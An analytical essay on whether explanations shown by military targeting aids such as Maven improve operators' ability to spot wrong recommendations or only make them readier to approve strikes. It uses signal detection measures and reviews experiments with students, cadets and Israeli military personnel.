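# Whether explanations in targeting aids improve operators' judgment or increase overtrust

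## What targeting aids show their operators, and how to tell better judgment from more agreement

A targeting aid is software that detects, labels or recommends possible military targets. An operator, who may be an analyst, a member of a targeting cell or a commander, accepts or rejects each one. Armed forces want such software to make a first pass over the data because drones, satellites and listening posts collect far more than analysts can look through. Some of the targets it puts forward are wrong. It may label a truck carrying pipes as a launcher, or recommend a house that was a command post last month but now has a family in it. Many people who write about military AI want the aid to show reasons so that the operator can catch such errors. Others worry because, in experiments on AI advice in general, reasons have often made people accept more of the advice, including bad advice.

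### From detection box to strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the main American example. Computer-vision models detect objects in satellite images or live drone video and put a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. Analysts review the labels. The detections appear on a map with data from many other sources (179 in the version US Central Command used in 2024). When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects on the surveillance feeds. The system also seems to have gained language-model assistants that answer questions in ordinary English and suggest courses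 of action, though CSIS bases this largely on interviews and on demonstrations by Palantir, which builds the system.

The operator's role can shrink much further. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reported in 2026 for the defence publisher Janes that Palantir can automate parts of the chain until a person approves the target and the software connects sensor to weapon. Such a system is still a targeting aid, though only just, because a person can accept or reject its recommendation. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary in the same place, counting target selection and the pairing of weapons with targets as decision support but excluding software that steers a missile in its last seconds or controls a swarm of drones.

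"Accept or reject" covers several judgments: whether the object is correctly labeled, whether the force may lawfully attack it now if so, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and which weapon to use. A reason that helps with one of these judgments may be useless for another. For example, the fuel and distance figures in Maven explain why one aircraft ranks above another, but they are no evidence that the truck in the yellow box is a launcher.

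### What an explanation can consist of

From here on, "explanation" means anything a display shows with a recommendation to indicate why the aid made it. The table lists the main kinds, with invented examples for an aid that has flagged a truck as a rocket launcher.

| Kind of explanation | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Source data | The drone frames and radar track behind the detection, with times and places |
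| Highlighted image regions | A heat map over the frame, brightest over a long shape on the truck bed |
| Factor weights | "Shape 50%, distance from an earlier launch site 30%, movement at night 20%" |
| Similar past cases | Three older images that analysts confirmed as launchers |
| Written reasons | "The vehicle stopped at a known launch site and has a raised rail" |
| Agreement between sources | Image model: launcher. Radar model: launcher. Signals model: no match |

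Source data is evidence about the truck, which a trained person can judge independently of the aid. Factor weights describe a calculation inside the software, so an operator who reads that shape counted for 50 per cent still does not know whether the shape is a launch rail or a bundle of pipes. The heat map, which computer scientists call a saliency map, shows which regions of the image most influenced a neural network's output, but not how the network used them. In a well-known example, the maps of a classifier's evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look almost the same.

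Reliability information gives how often the aid is right, such as "correct in 83 per cent of daytime detections", or its confidence level in the current case. Unlike an explanation, it gives no reasons. Human-factors researchers also use the term "transparency" for how much of an aid's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes the display shows. A highly transparent display usually combines several of the kinds in the table.

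### The dispute over explainability

Explainability has had official backing for a decade. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a programme on the premise that future soldiers would need explainable AI to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machines. NATO made "Explainability and Traceability" a core principle of its first AI strategy. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense have named explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI.

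In *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, criticizes governments for having since neglected the aim of explainability. NATO's revised strategy sets no goals for it, and the US-led political declaration on military AI of 2023 does not mention it. Sullivan argues from three duties in the law of war. Distinction obliges an attacker to tell military targets from civilians. No fixed definition settles whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, and the US naval handbook calls for an honest determination from the available facts, which is hard to make about an output whose basis is hidden. Proportionality obliges a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but software may already have done some of that weighing in a way the commander cannot inspect. The duty to take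 precautions includes verifying the target, which a commander can hardly do without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the software weighed it.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, grants that explanations have value, but mostly for engineers, who need to know why a system failed. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI worth explaining. The user of a missile that homes on radar emissions, for example, only needs to be able to predict where it will go. For opaque systems with a person who can intervene, Wood sees a dilemma. An explanation short enough to read in combat will leave out many of the subtle factors behind the output, perhaps including the one that is wrong, while an explanation full enough to expose the fault will take time that the operator lacks and may require an engineer's training to follow. An operator who has watched the aid do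 well, and has come to read its explanations as justifications, may also fail to notice a flawed one. Wood fears that explainability will become a "check box" for armed forces, and that they will hand the system to people with general training who have never learned how it behaves. Wood would rather have handlers who train with one system for a long time and know when it is likely to go wrong, much as a dog handler knows a dog.

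Neither Sullivan nor Wood tests any operators. Sullivan establishes that a commander needs grounds for an attack, but it does not follow that a displayed explanation supplies good ones. Wood describes how an explanation could mislead but gives no figures on how often it does. They are also partly discussing different situations, since much of Wood's article concerns weapons that act with nobody watching, for which an on-screen explanation is useless. They disagree about a person who sees a recommendation on the screen and can refuse it. For that person, Sullivan's argument requires that explanations make wrong recommendations easier to spot, while Wood warns that they may make a recommendation easier to accept whether or not it is sound. Researchers can measure these two effects separately.

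### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers

Adherence means following an aid's recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, and over-reliance means following one that is wrong. Both are behaviour, while trust is an attitude. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do. Overtrust can lead to over-reliance, and so can automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting or discounting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good.

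The measurement comes from signal detection theory, a framework for decisions on noisy evidence that psychologists apply to anything from faint tones to medical diagnosis. Its use here rests on a point that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts plainly: observed accuracy reflects both how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and how cautiously that person sets the bar for saying yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed looking at the human overseer of an AI system in this way. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the ResQu model (2018) for short, had earlier applied the theory to a weapon system, with the presence of a target as the signal and "engage" as the response. For the present question the signal is that the recommendation is right. Accepting a right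 recommendation is a hit, and H is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. Accepting a wrong one is a false alarm, and F is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. Two numbers follow, by formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out among others:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

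It helps to picture what the operator is doing. Each recommendation leaves some impression of how sound it is. Right ones look sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, and the operator accepts whatever looks sounder than some private cut-off. The number d′ (say "d-prime") is the distance between the average impression from right recommendations and the average impression from wrong ones. It measures discrimination. If d′ is zero, the operator accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate and might as well not be there. The number c says where the cut-off stands, and it measures response bias, the general readiness to accept. Negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting, positive c towards rejecting. (The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width. They also break down when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so researchers commonly add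 half an acceptance to each count and one recommendation to each total.)

### One hundred recommendations

In an invented example, an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. With no explanation on the display, the operator accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. H is 64/80, or 0.80, and F is 8/20, or 0.40. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.3. The operator makes 76 correct decisions, accepting 64 right recommendations and refusing 12 wrong ones. The same operator then gets a persuasive explanation with each recommendation, and after that a useful one.

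| Display | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 8 | 76 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Persuasive explanation | 74 | 13 | 81 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Useful explanation | 72 | 4 | 88 | 2.1 | −0.2 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 76 to 81, but it also raises the number of wrong targets approved from 8 to 13. The operator's discrimination is unchanged, and the operator is only readier to approve. Because the aid is right four times out of five, approving more often increases accuracy. Someone who approved all 100 recommendations without looking would score 80, more than the operator scored without an explanation. A study that reported only accuracy would therefore make the persuasive explanation look like a success. With the useful explanation, the operator accepts more of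 the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones, and d′ nearly doubles.

The persuasive explanation's measured effect on accuracy depends on the aid as much as on the operator. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but only 50 of the 100 recommendations were right, the operator without explanations would make 70 correct decisions and the operator with persuasive ones about 64. The same change in behaviour would then look like a loss instead of an improvement, even though each operator's d′ and c would not have changed.

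Accuracy is also a poor measure here because it counts a missed launcher and a bombed family as one error each, though the law treats them differently. Wood points to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. In signal-detection terms, this means keeping the cut-off high, and the persuasive explanation lowers it. Conversely, a display that only made operators more suspicious would reduce wrong approvals without changing d′. Such a display might be well worth having in a war, but it would also lead them to reject more valid targets, and it would not improve their judgment.

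All this requires agreement on what counts as a correct judgment. For identification, there is a correct answer in principle, since the truck either is a launcher or is not. There is no agreed answer to whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, so d′ is of little use for assessing the part of Sullivan's argument that concerns proportionality.

### The same pattern in real data

The example is invented, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right in 75 per cent of cases. Accuracy was 61.8 per cent in the group that saw only the advice and 66.9 per cent in the group that saw the most explanation, but the share of wrong advice that people overrode was 43.8 per cent in the first group and only 35.4 per cent in the second. The formulas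 give a d′ of about 0.3 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, and a c of −0.3 and −0.6, so most of the difference is in readiness to agree.

The fall in overriding could be due to chance, because the differences among the experiment's four groups on wrong-advice trials were not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Most studies of this sort share this weakness. A good aid is seldom wrong, so there are few wrong recommendations from which to estimate F, and an experiment needs far fewer trials to detect a rise in hits than an equal rise in false alarms. When a study reports that explanations raised correct acceptance with "no significant effect" on over-reliance, the finding about over-reliance deserves much less confidence than the finding about correct acceptance.

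Values of d′ and c also depend on which decisions are counted. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and examined the cases where people's own judgment conflicted with the advice. In those cases, people took the advice 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, a clear lean towards rejecting advice, whereas the car buyers leaned towards accepting it. Some of that difference may be real, but some must come from leaving out the easy agreements, so comparing displays within one study is safer than comparing numbers across studies. Sixteen conditions in the Berger data included some explanation or accompanying information, and they showed no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c. However, none of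 the tasks was military, and the conditions mixed heat maps, highlighted words and examples, so one kind of explanation could still help even if the average shows no clear benefit.

### Why trust scores and approval times are not enough

Questionnaires that ask operators whether they trust their equipment predict their behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. In the same study, people who made more use of the AI's explanations gave higher scores, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence gave lower ones. Lee and See had given reasons to expect a gap between attitudes and behaviour, since workload, self-confidence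 and lack of time all affect whether people act on their trust.

A high trust score is good only if the aid deserves that trust, and a questionnaire can't show whether it does, however accurately it measures trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found the same gap in some behavioural measures. The rate at which people agree with an AI, or switch to its answer, doesn't show whether the answer was correct. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and only 13 reported over-reliance separately, although the review had selected studies for having objective measures of this sort.

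Public debate focuses more on approval speed, largely because journalists have reported very short approval times from Gaza. If verifying a target means watching ten minutes of video, an operator who approves it in twenty seconds has not verified it. But speed alone does not distinguish the operators in the table above. A useful explanation might speed up approval by pointing straight to the launch rail, while a persuasive one might slow it down by adding a paragraph to read. In the used-car experiment, the software showed every listing for at least 20 seconds, and people still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

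Computing F requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know this because they planted the errors or checked the answers beforehand. In a war, people may discover that an approved recommendation was wrong only after the strike, if at all, and they may never learn which rejections were correct.

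## How far people follow a targeting aid that gives no reasons

The effect of an explanation depends on how far operators already follow the aid. If they approve most wrong recommendations without an explanation, a persuasive one can do little further harm, and a useful one could prevent many errors. If they mostly ignore the aid, a persuasive explanation could do much more harm. Three experiments with military tasks measured how people respond when the aid gives only an answer, and the results differed widely. In one, people gave up more than half of their correct answers when the aid contradicted them. In another, they almost entirely ignored it.

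### A robot with random answers

The highest rates come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 students played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 destinations. At each destination, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 650 milliseconds each, with a mark that meant either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot, either standing in the room or projected life-size on a screen, gave its own answer. The student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had first shown the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths too.

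The robot agreed with the student half the time, regardless of whether the student was right. It had told students that it could make mistakes, and they got no feedback during the task on whether any answer was right. When the robot agreed, students kept their answer in 98.8 per cent of cases. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent. A second experiment gave the same task online to 423 adults in the United States. They reversed in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

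A reversal isn't always a mistake, since a student who had the mark wrong was right to change. With only two possible answers, a robot that contradicts a correct student must be wrong, and a robot that contradicts a mistaken student must be right. If the students were as accurate before a disagreement as they were overall, the published percentages imply that they gave way to about 53 per cent of the wrong contradictions and 72 per cent of the right ones. That is a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.3. Berger and colleagues' pooled data, also limited to such conflicts, gave a similar d′ but a c of +0.6. So the students were about as good at telling right advice from wrong as people in other experiments, and far readier to give way. (The same arithmetic for the online group gives 70 per cent for wrong contradictions and 62 for right ones. This clashes with the finding, in the same paper,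 that people who had been right were less likely to reverse, so "about two thirds" is as precise as one should be for that group.)

The students were no more confident after reversing their answers than before. They had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 in the answers they later reversed and 66 in the ones they kept. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although all it had done to justify this was agree with them in a practice trial, as it was programmed to do. Switching is sensible for someone with a shaky memory and a partner who seems competent. The participants' mistake was in what they believed about the robot's ability, so they overtrusted it as well as over-relying on it.

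The robot's human likeness had little effect on how often participants reversed their decisions. In the online experiment, participants advised by a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box reversed in 65.1 per cent of disagreements, against 67.9 per cent for those advised by the humanoid. The result is therefore more relevant to a label on a screen than the use of a robot might suggest.

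Holbrook and colleagues caution that they did not design the task to model real targeting, and that it bears no resemblance to military procedures for detecting threats. The most important difference is that the photograph participants saw again contained no evidence of which mark the building had carried, so they could check the robot's answer only against memory. The figures of 58 and 67 per cent are also not rates of wrongful strikes. People in both experiments were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies, and the researchers suggest that bad advice to attack may be easier to resist than bad advice to hold fire.

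### Cadets who trusted their own eyes

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports a 2024 experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. They asked 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners at a remote weapon, covering colleagues from 500 metres away. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger came into view and eventually produced an object, either a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets aimed a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. The correct decision was to shoot only the people with weapons. A third of the clips had correct labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial targeting aid. Another third had wrong labels, and the rest had none.

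The labels had no significant effect. Among the 54 cadets in the first round, 78.6 per cent of decisions were correct with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for 27 other cadets. The figures for this group, in the same order, were 69.4, 66.7 and 72.2 per cent. (The report assigns these percentages to the camera-and-rifle clips alone, but their averages match its totals for both sets.) The cadets with blurred footage did best when the labels were wrong, but this is probably noise.

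Each percentage in the blurred round comes from 108 decisions, so the difference between any two of them has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, even if we treat every decision as independent. We can therefore learn little from that round. The clear round had twice as many decisions, which narrows the margin to about 8 points. Wrong labels lowered accuracy there by 2.3 points and are unlikely to have lowered it by much more than 10. In the first robot experiment, accuracy on the trials with wrong advice works out at about 34 per cent, some 38 points below the students' accuracy when they worked alone. An effect of that size would have been obvious among the Australian cadets.

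Clear footage only partly explains the cadets' indifference to the labels, because they made many mistakes that a correct label could have prevented. The researchers estimate that when a figure in military clothing had a wrong label, cadets decided correctly 93.7 per cent of the time if the figure held a rifle, but only 32.1 per cent of the time if it held a camera, which had an unusual shape. By that estimate, they shot about two thirds of these figures when they held the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues elsewhere describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. Most cadets were also confident in their decisions when they were wrong. Their indifference to the labels protected them from bad advice, but it was not a sign of good judgment.

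The cadets' ability to spot wrong labels is a better explanation for their distrust than the warning in their briefing that labels could be incorrect. Many of them reported that after the first mistake they noticed, they stopped trusting the labels in later clips. There were four wrong labels in 12 clips, so they never had to wait long for the first. Rejecting an aid after seeing it err is a familiar form of algorithm aversion, which also appeared among Israeli military personnel who used a replica targeting system. It did the cadets little harm, since half of all the labels were wrong. Warnings can have some effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that, in a task of classifying tissue samples, people who had been warned were less prone to carry an AI's errors over into their own later work. But Holbrook's robot also announced that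 it could be wrong, and people followed it anyway. Its advice was just as worthless as the labels, but its users had no means of finding out.

The slow pace of the clips, which some cadets complained about, must have helped too, because people need a label less when they have time to watch a stranger's hands.

### West Point cadets and the public

The remaining experiment began as a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Respondents decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look and features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could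 change their answer. The adviser was described either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing both. Horowitz and Kahn argued at the time that there was no reason to expect the public to differ on this task from the military personnel who would do it.

That assumption didn't hold up well. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The public changed their answers after 11.6 per cent of recommendations and the cadets after 6.5 per cent. (The summary tables in the same paper have 23 and 14 per cent. The paper doesn't account for the gap, though the cadets switch at around 60 per cent of the public's rate on either version.)

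Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets are "better calibrated", mainly because their responses depended on how the adviser was described. Cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent from one still in testing. The public switched after 11.7 and 11.4 per cent, so the description made no real difference to them. Neither group distinguished much between an AI and a human adviser. The cadets were also more sceptical in general. Among them, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed were ahead by 27 points.

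Calibration usually means relying more on an aid that is right more often. In this experiment the two kinds of adviser were equally accurate, because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation would be correct. The cadets responded to a sentence about testing. Taking such a sentence seriously is a good habit, but it is different from noticing that a particular recommendation is wrong, and cadets who do it could be misled by a supplier who exaggerated the testing.

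Kahn and colleagues report that, in the easier rounds, the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 cases). The number of trials used to calculate these rates matches all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those where the advice was right. In their statistical model, the rates for trials with wrong advice only are 18.2 and 8.3 per cent. Even these seem to include trials in which the respondent had already given the same wrong answer as the aid, so had no answer to change. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If they did equally well in the test, the public gave up roughly 35 per cent of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets roughly 11 per cent. These estimates have a wide margin of error, but they are closer to Holbrook's measure than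 the published rates are.

The same problem affects the finding that cadets and the public were equally prone to algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice. But if cadets were right in about three quarters of the trials, correct advice can have contradicted them in only about a quarter, so they can't have rejected it in 44 per cent. The count probably includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

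### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think military education probably made the cadets more careful, though they say they can't prove it. The gap between the cadets and the public remains after statistical adjustment for practice accuracy, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex, which supports their view. But the two groups also differ in several ways unrelated to training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people first-hand experience of confident AI errors. The cadets were nearly all preparing for the same career in one country, while the public came from nine. The cadets were also much better at recognizing the aircraft, and five practice rounds measure that skill crudely, so adjusting for them may not remove its effect. Testing cadets on arrival and again before they graduate would separate the effects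 of training and selection far better.

It is also unclear what sort of training would work. In the nine-country survey, people with a middling background in AI relied on its advice most. Their predicted chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more reliant. In the comparison with West Point, however, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

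People with military training readily change their judgments on advice when there is no fact to check. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, and were then asked how they would trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in a hypothetical war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 48 per cent of cadets changed their judgment, with almost no difference between robot and human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. These changes do not count as over-reliance, because the dilemma has no agreed answer.

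Medicine offers a cleaner test of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced readers' accuracy still fell by nearly half. They could see the image themselves, but they had not seen the system make an early, visible mistake like the one that put the Australian cadets on their guard.

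### What to assume before adding reasons

The table compares the military experiments. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the share of correct answers that people abandoned because of wrong advice.

| Experiment | What people could check | Warning about the aid | Did its errors come to light? | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students and online adults | Nothing but memory | The robot called itself fallible | No | About 53% (students), about two thirds (online) |
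| Kahn and colleagues, young members of the public | Partly hidden aircraft, seen for seconds | Half the advisers were "still undergoing testing" | No | About 35% |
| Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets | The same | The same | No | About 11% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, Australian cadets, clear footage | Clear video for about 20 seconds | The briefing said labels could be wrong | Often, on screen | About 3%, and probably under 15% |

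Every group heard some sort of warning, so warnings alone don't explain why some groups followed the aids more than others. What researchers say about an aid can still matter, as it did for students who searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers. Both cadet groups were among those who followed the aids least, but they were also the people best able to judge the image for themselves. The public in the aircraft task could see the same wings and tails as the West Point cadets but did barely better than chance in practice, so most had little ability to check the aid against the picture. This may be why hiding more of the aircraft and cutting the time raised switching in the full survey by only about 3 percentage points, since most respondents had little skill at identifying the aircraft to begin with.

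The baseline rate of over-reliance depends on whether the operator can check the recommendation by looking. For a trained operator who can, such as one with a clear daylight view of a truck and its supposed launch rail, a reasonable starting assumption is that they will follow a tenth of the aid's wrong recommendations. For an operator who can't, the assumption should be half or more. This higher rate applies when the aid uses phone records to link a house to an enemy commander, because the drone footage doesn't show who is inside.

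The lower figure is probably an underestimate for an aid in service. All the aids in the table were right about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly field such an inaccurate one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a good aid succeed for weeks is much like the radiologists after their first ten mammograms.

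## Israeli military personnel and a replica targeting system

Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross tested an aid that gave reasons for its answers, unlike those in the military experiments so far. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they built a replica of the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They report strong "algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and that "explainable AI" features reduced this aversion and prompted more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

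This study is probably the most direct test to date of explanations in a targeting display. Its main result concerns how willing people were to approve strikes, but willingness can rise either because people judge targets better or because the display is more convincing. The experiments do not seem able to distinguish these two causes.

### The scenarios and the added data

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, describes a survey experiment planned by three researchers. Participants would assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI or human analysts, in a simulated scenario. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable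 for its mistakes. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that people were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

The explanations appeared in the second experiment. Schneier (2026) reproduced the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a post on a security blog, and a commenter who had read the paper wrote that the second set of strike scenarios included three points of source data. If that description is complete, the "explainable" version showed people some of the intelligence about the target but nothing about how the software had processed it.

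The abstract does not name the original system. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, gives an example of what such a system can display. It describes Gospel, an Israeli system that reportedly uses intercepted communications, surveillance and other data to show where militants are and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.

In the abstract and the Carnegie essay, the researchers give the direction of the effects but not their size. The abstract says the added information "reduces" the aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that it "eliminated" the gap between the groups. Both could be true if a gap remained but was too small to be statistically significant. If the researchers divided the participants evenly between the two experiments, and then between AI and human sources, each group had about 500 people. With one decision per person, the difference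 between two such groups has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so a remaining gap of 5 points could easily have gone undetected. The change in that difference from one experiment to the other has a margin of about 9 points. Several decisions per person would narrow these margins, and splitting the results by level of civilian harm would widen them.

The experiments may also be hard to compare because participants may not have been randomly assigned to receive explanations. The reader's comment suggests that everyone in the second experiment saw source data and nobody in the first did. If so, the two groups could have differed in rank or experience, or in what had happened in the war the month they took part.

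### What the aversion amounts to

Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias. However, the study compared an AI with a human officer, so it could miss automation bias if people trusted the officer even more uncritically. Suppose that people check no recommendations, and approve 90 of every 100 strikes that an officer recommends and 80 of every 100 that an AI recommends. By this comparison they are averse to the AI, even though they let most of its errors through. Ruling out automation bias would require knowing how often people approved AI recommendations that they had grounds to refuse.

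Preferring the human officer isn't always a mistake, either. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* describes a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer human decision-makers without clear evidence about which performs better. Unless the researchers told participants how accurate each source was, the Israeli result fits this description, unlike the distrust of the Australian cadets, who had seen the labels fail. The mechanisms of aversion listed in the paper include a desire for agency, a moral reaction against judgment by algorithms, and a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm doesn't. Source data might weaken that belief in experts, and might satisfy the desire for agency by giving the operator something to judge. It would do little to address the moral objection of an officer who thinks it wrong for a machine to pick out people to kill.

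The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise even if people's trust in AI stays the same, because they may require more certainty when the stakes are higher. For example, an officer might believe that human analysts are right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. If the officer wants to be 60 per cent sure of the target before striking an isolated shed and 85 per cent sure before striking an occupied apartment block, the word of either is enough for the shed, but only the analyst's is enough for the apartment block. Most people would want an officer to be stricter about the apartment block. An explanation that leads the officer to approve that strike on the AI's word is an improvement only if it gives real grounds for being surer.

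According to the same reader on Schneier's blog, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and people with more technological literacy were more certain of their decisions. The first three traits probably reflect a general willingness to strike. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, reports research in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept unintended civilian deaths, whether the war involved real adversaries, partners or fictional countries. To show that a trait affects trust in AI, researchers would have to find that it changes the difference between people's responses to the AI and to the human source. As for certainty, the Australian cadets were mostly confident even when they were wrong. The traits still matter to an armed force that fields an aid,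 because two officers who see the same display may use very different thresholds for approving a strike.

A survey also can't reproduce the pressure of a war. Another commenter on the blog wondered whether the participants would have decided differently if nobody had been studying them. Someone who distrusts an AI in an experiment may still approve its targets with little scrutiny on a long shift. That is one way to reconcile the result with the allegation, recounted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), that analysts in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from the Lavender system.

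### Two ways to reach seventy approvals

Shereshevsky's statement that more detailed information eliminated the gap is consistent with a change in either approval rate, or in both. Suppose, with invented figures, that people without source data approve 70 per cent of strikes recommended by a human officer and 55 per cent of those recommended by an AI. The added data could raise the AI's figure to 70, lower the human officer's to 55, or bring both to a figure in between. If only the human officer's figure fell, the explanations made people warier of their colleagues and led to no additional strikes.

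The abstract mentions reduced aversion, which suggests that participants approved AI recommendations more often. But a rise in approvals from 55 to 70 per cent could happen in very different ways. The table shows two, for an aid that makes 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right.

| Display | Approved in total | Right ones approved (of 80) | Wrong ones approved (of 20) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
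| No source data | 55 | 48 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Source data that persuade | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Source data that inform | 70 | 66 | 4 | 1.8 |

Showing operators source data leads them to approve three more wrong targets than before with one kind of data and three fewer with the other. A researcher who counts only approvals, as in the "Approved in total" column, will report the same success for both.

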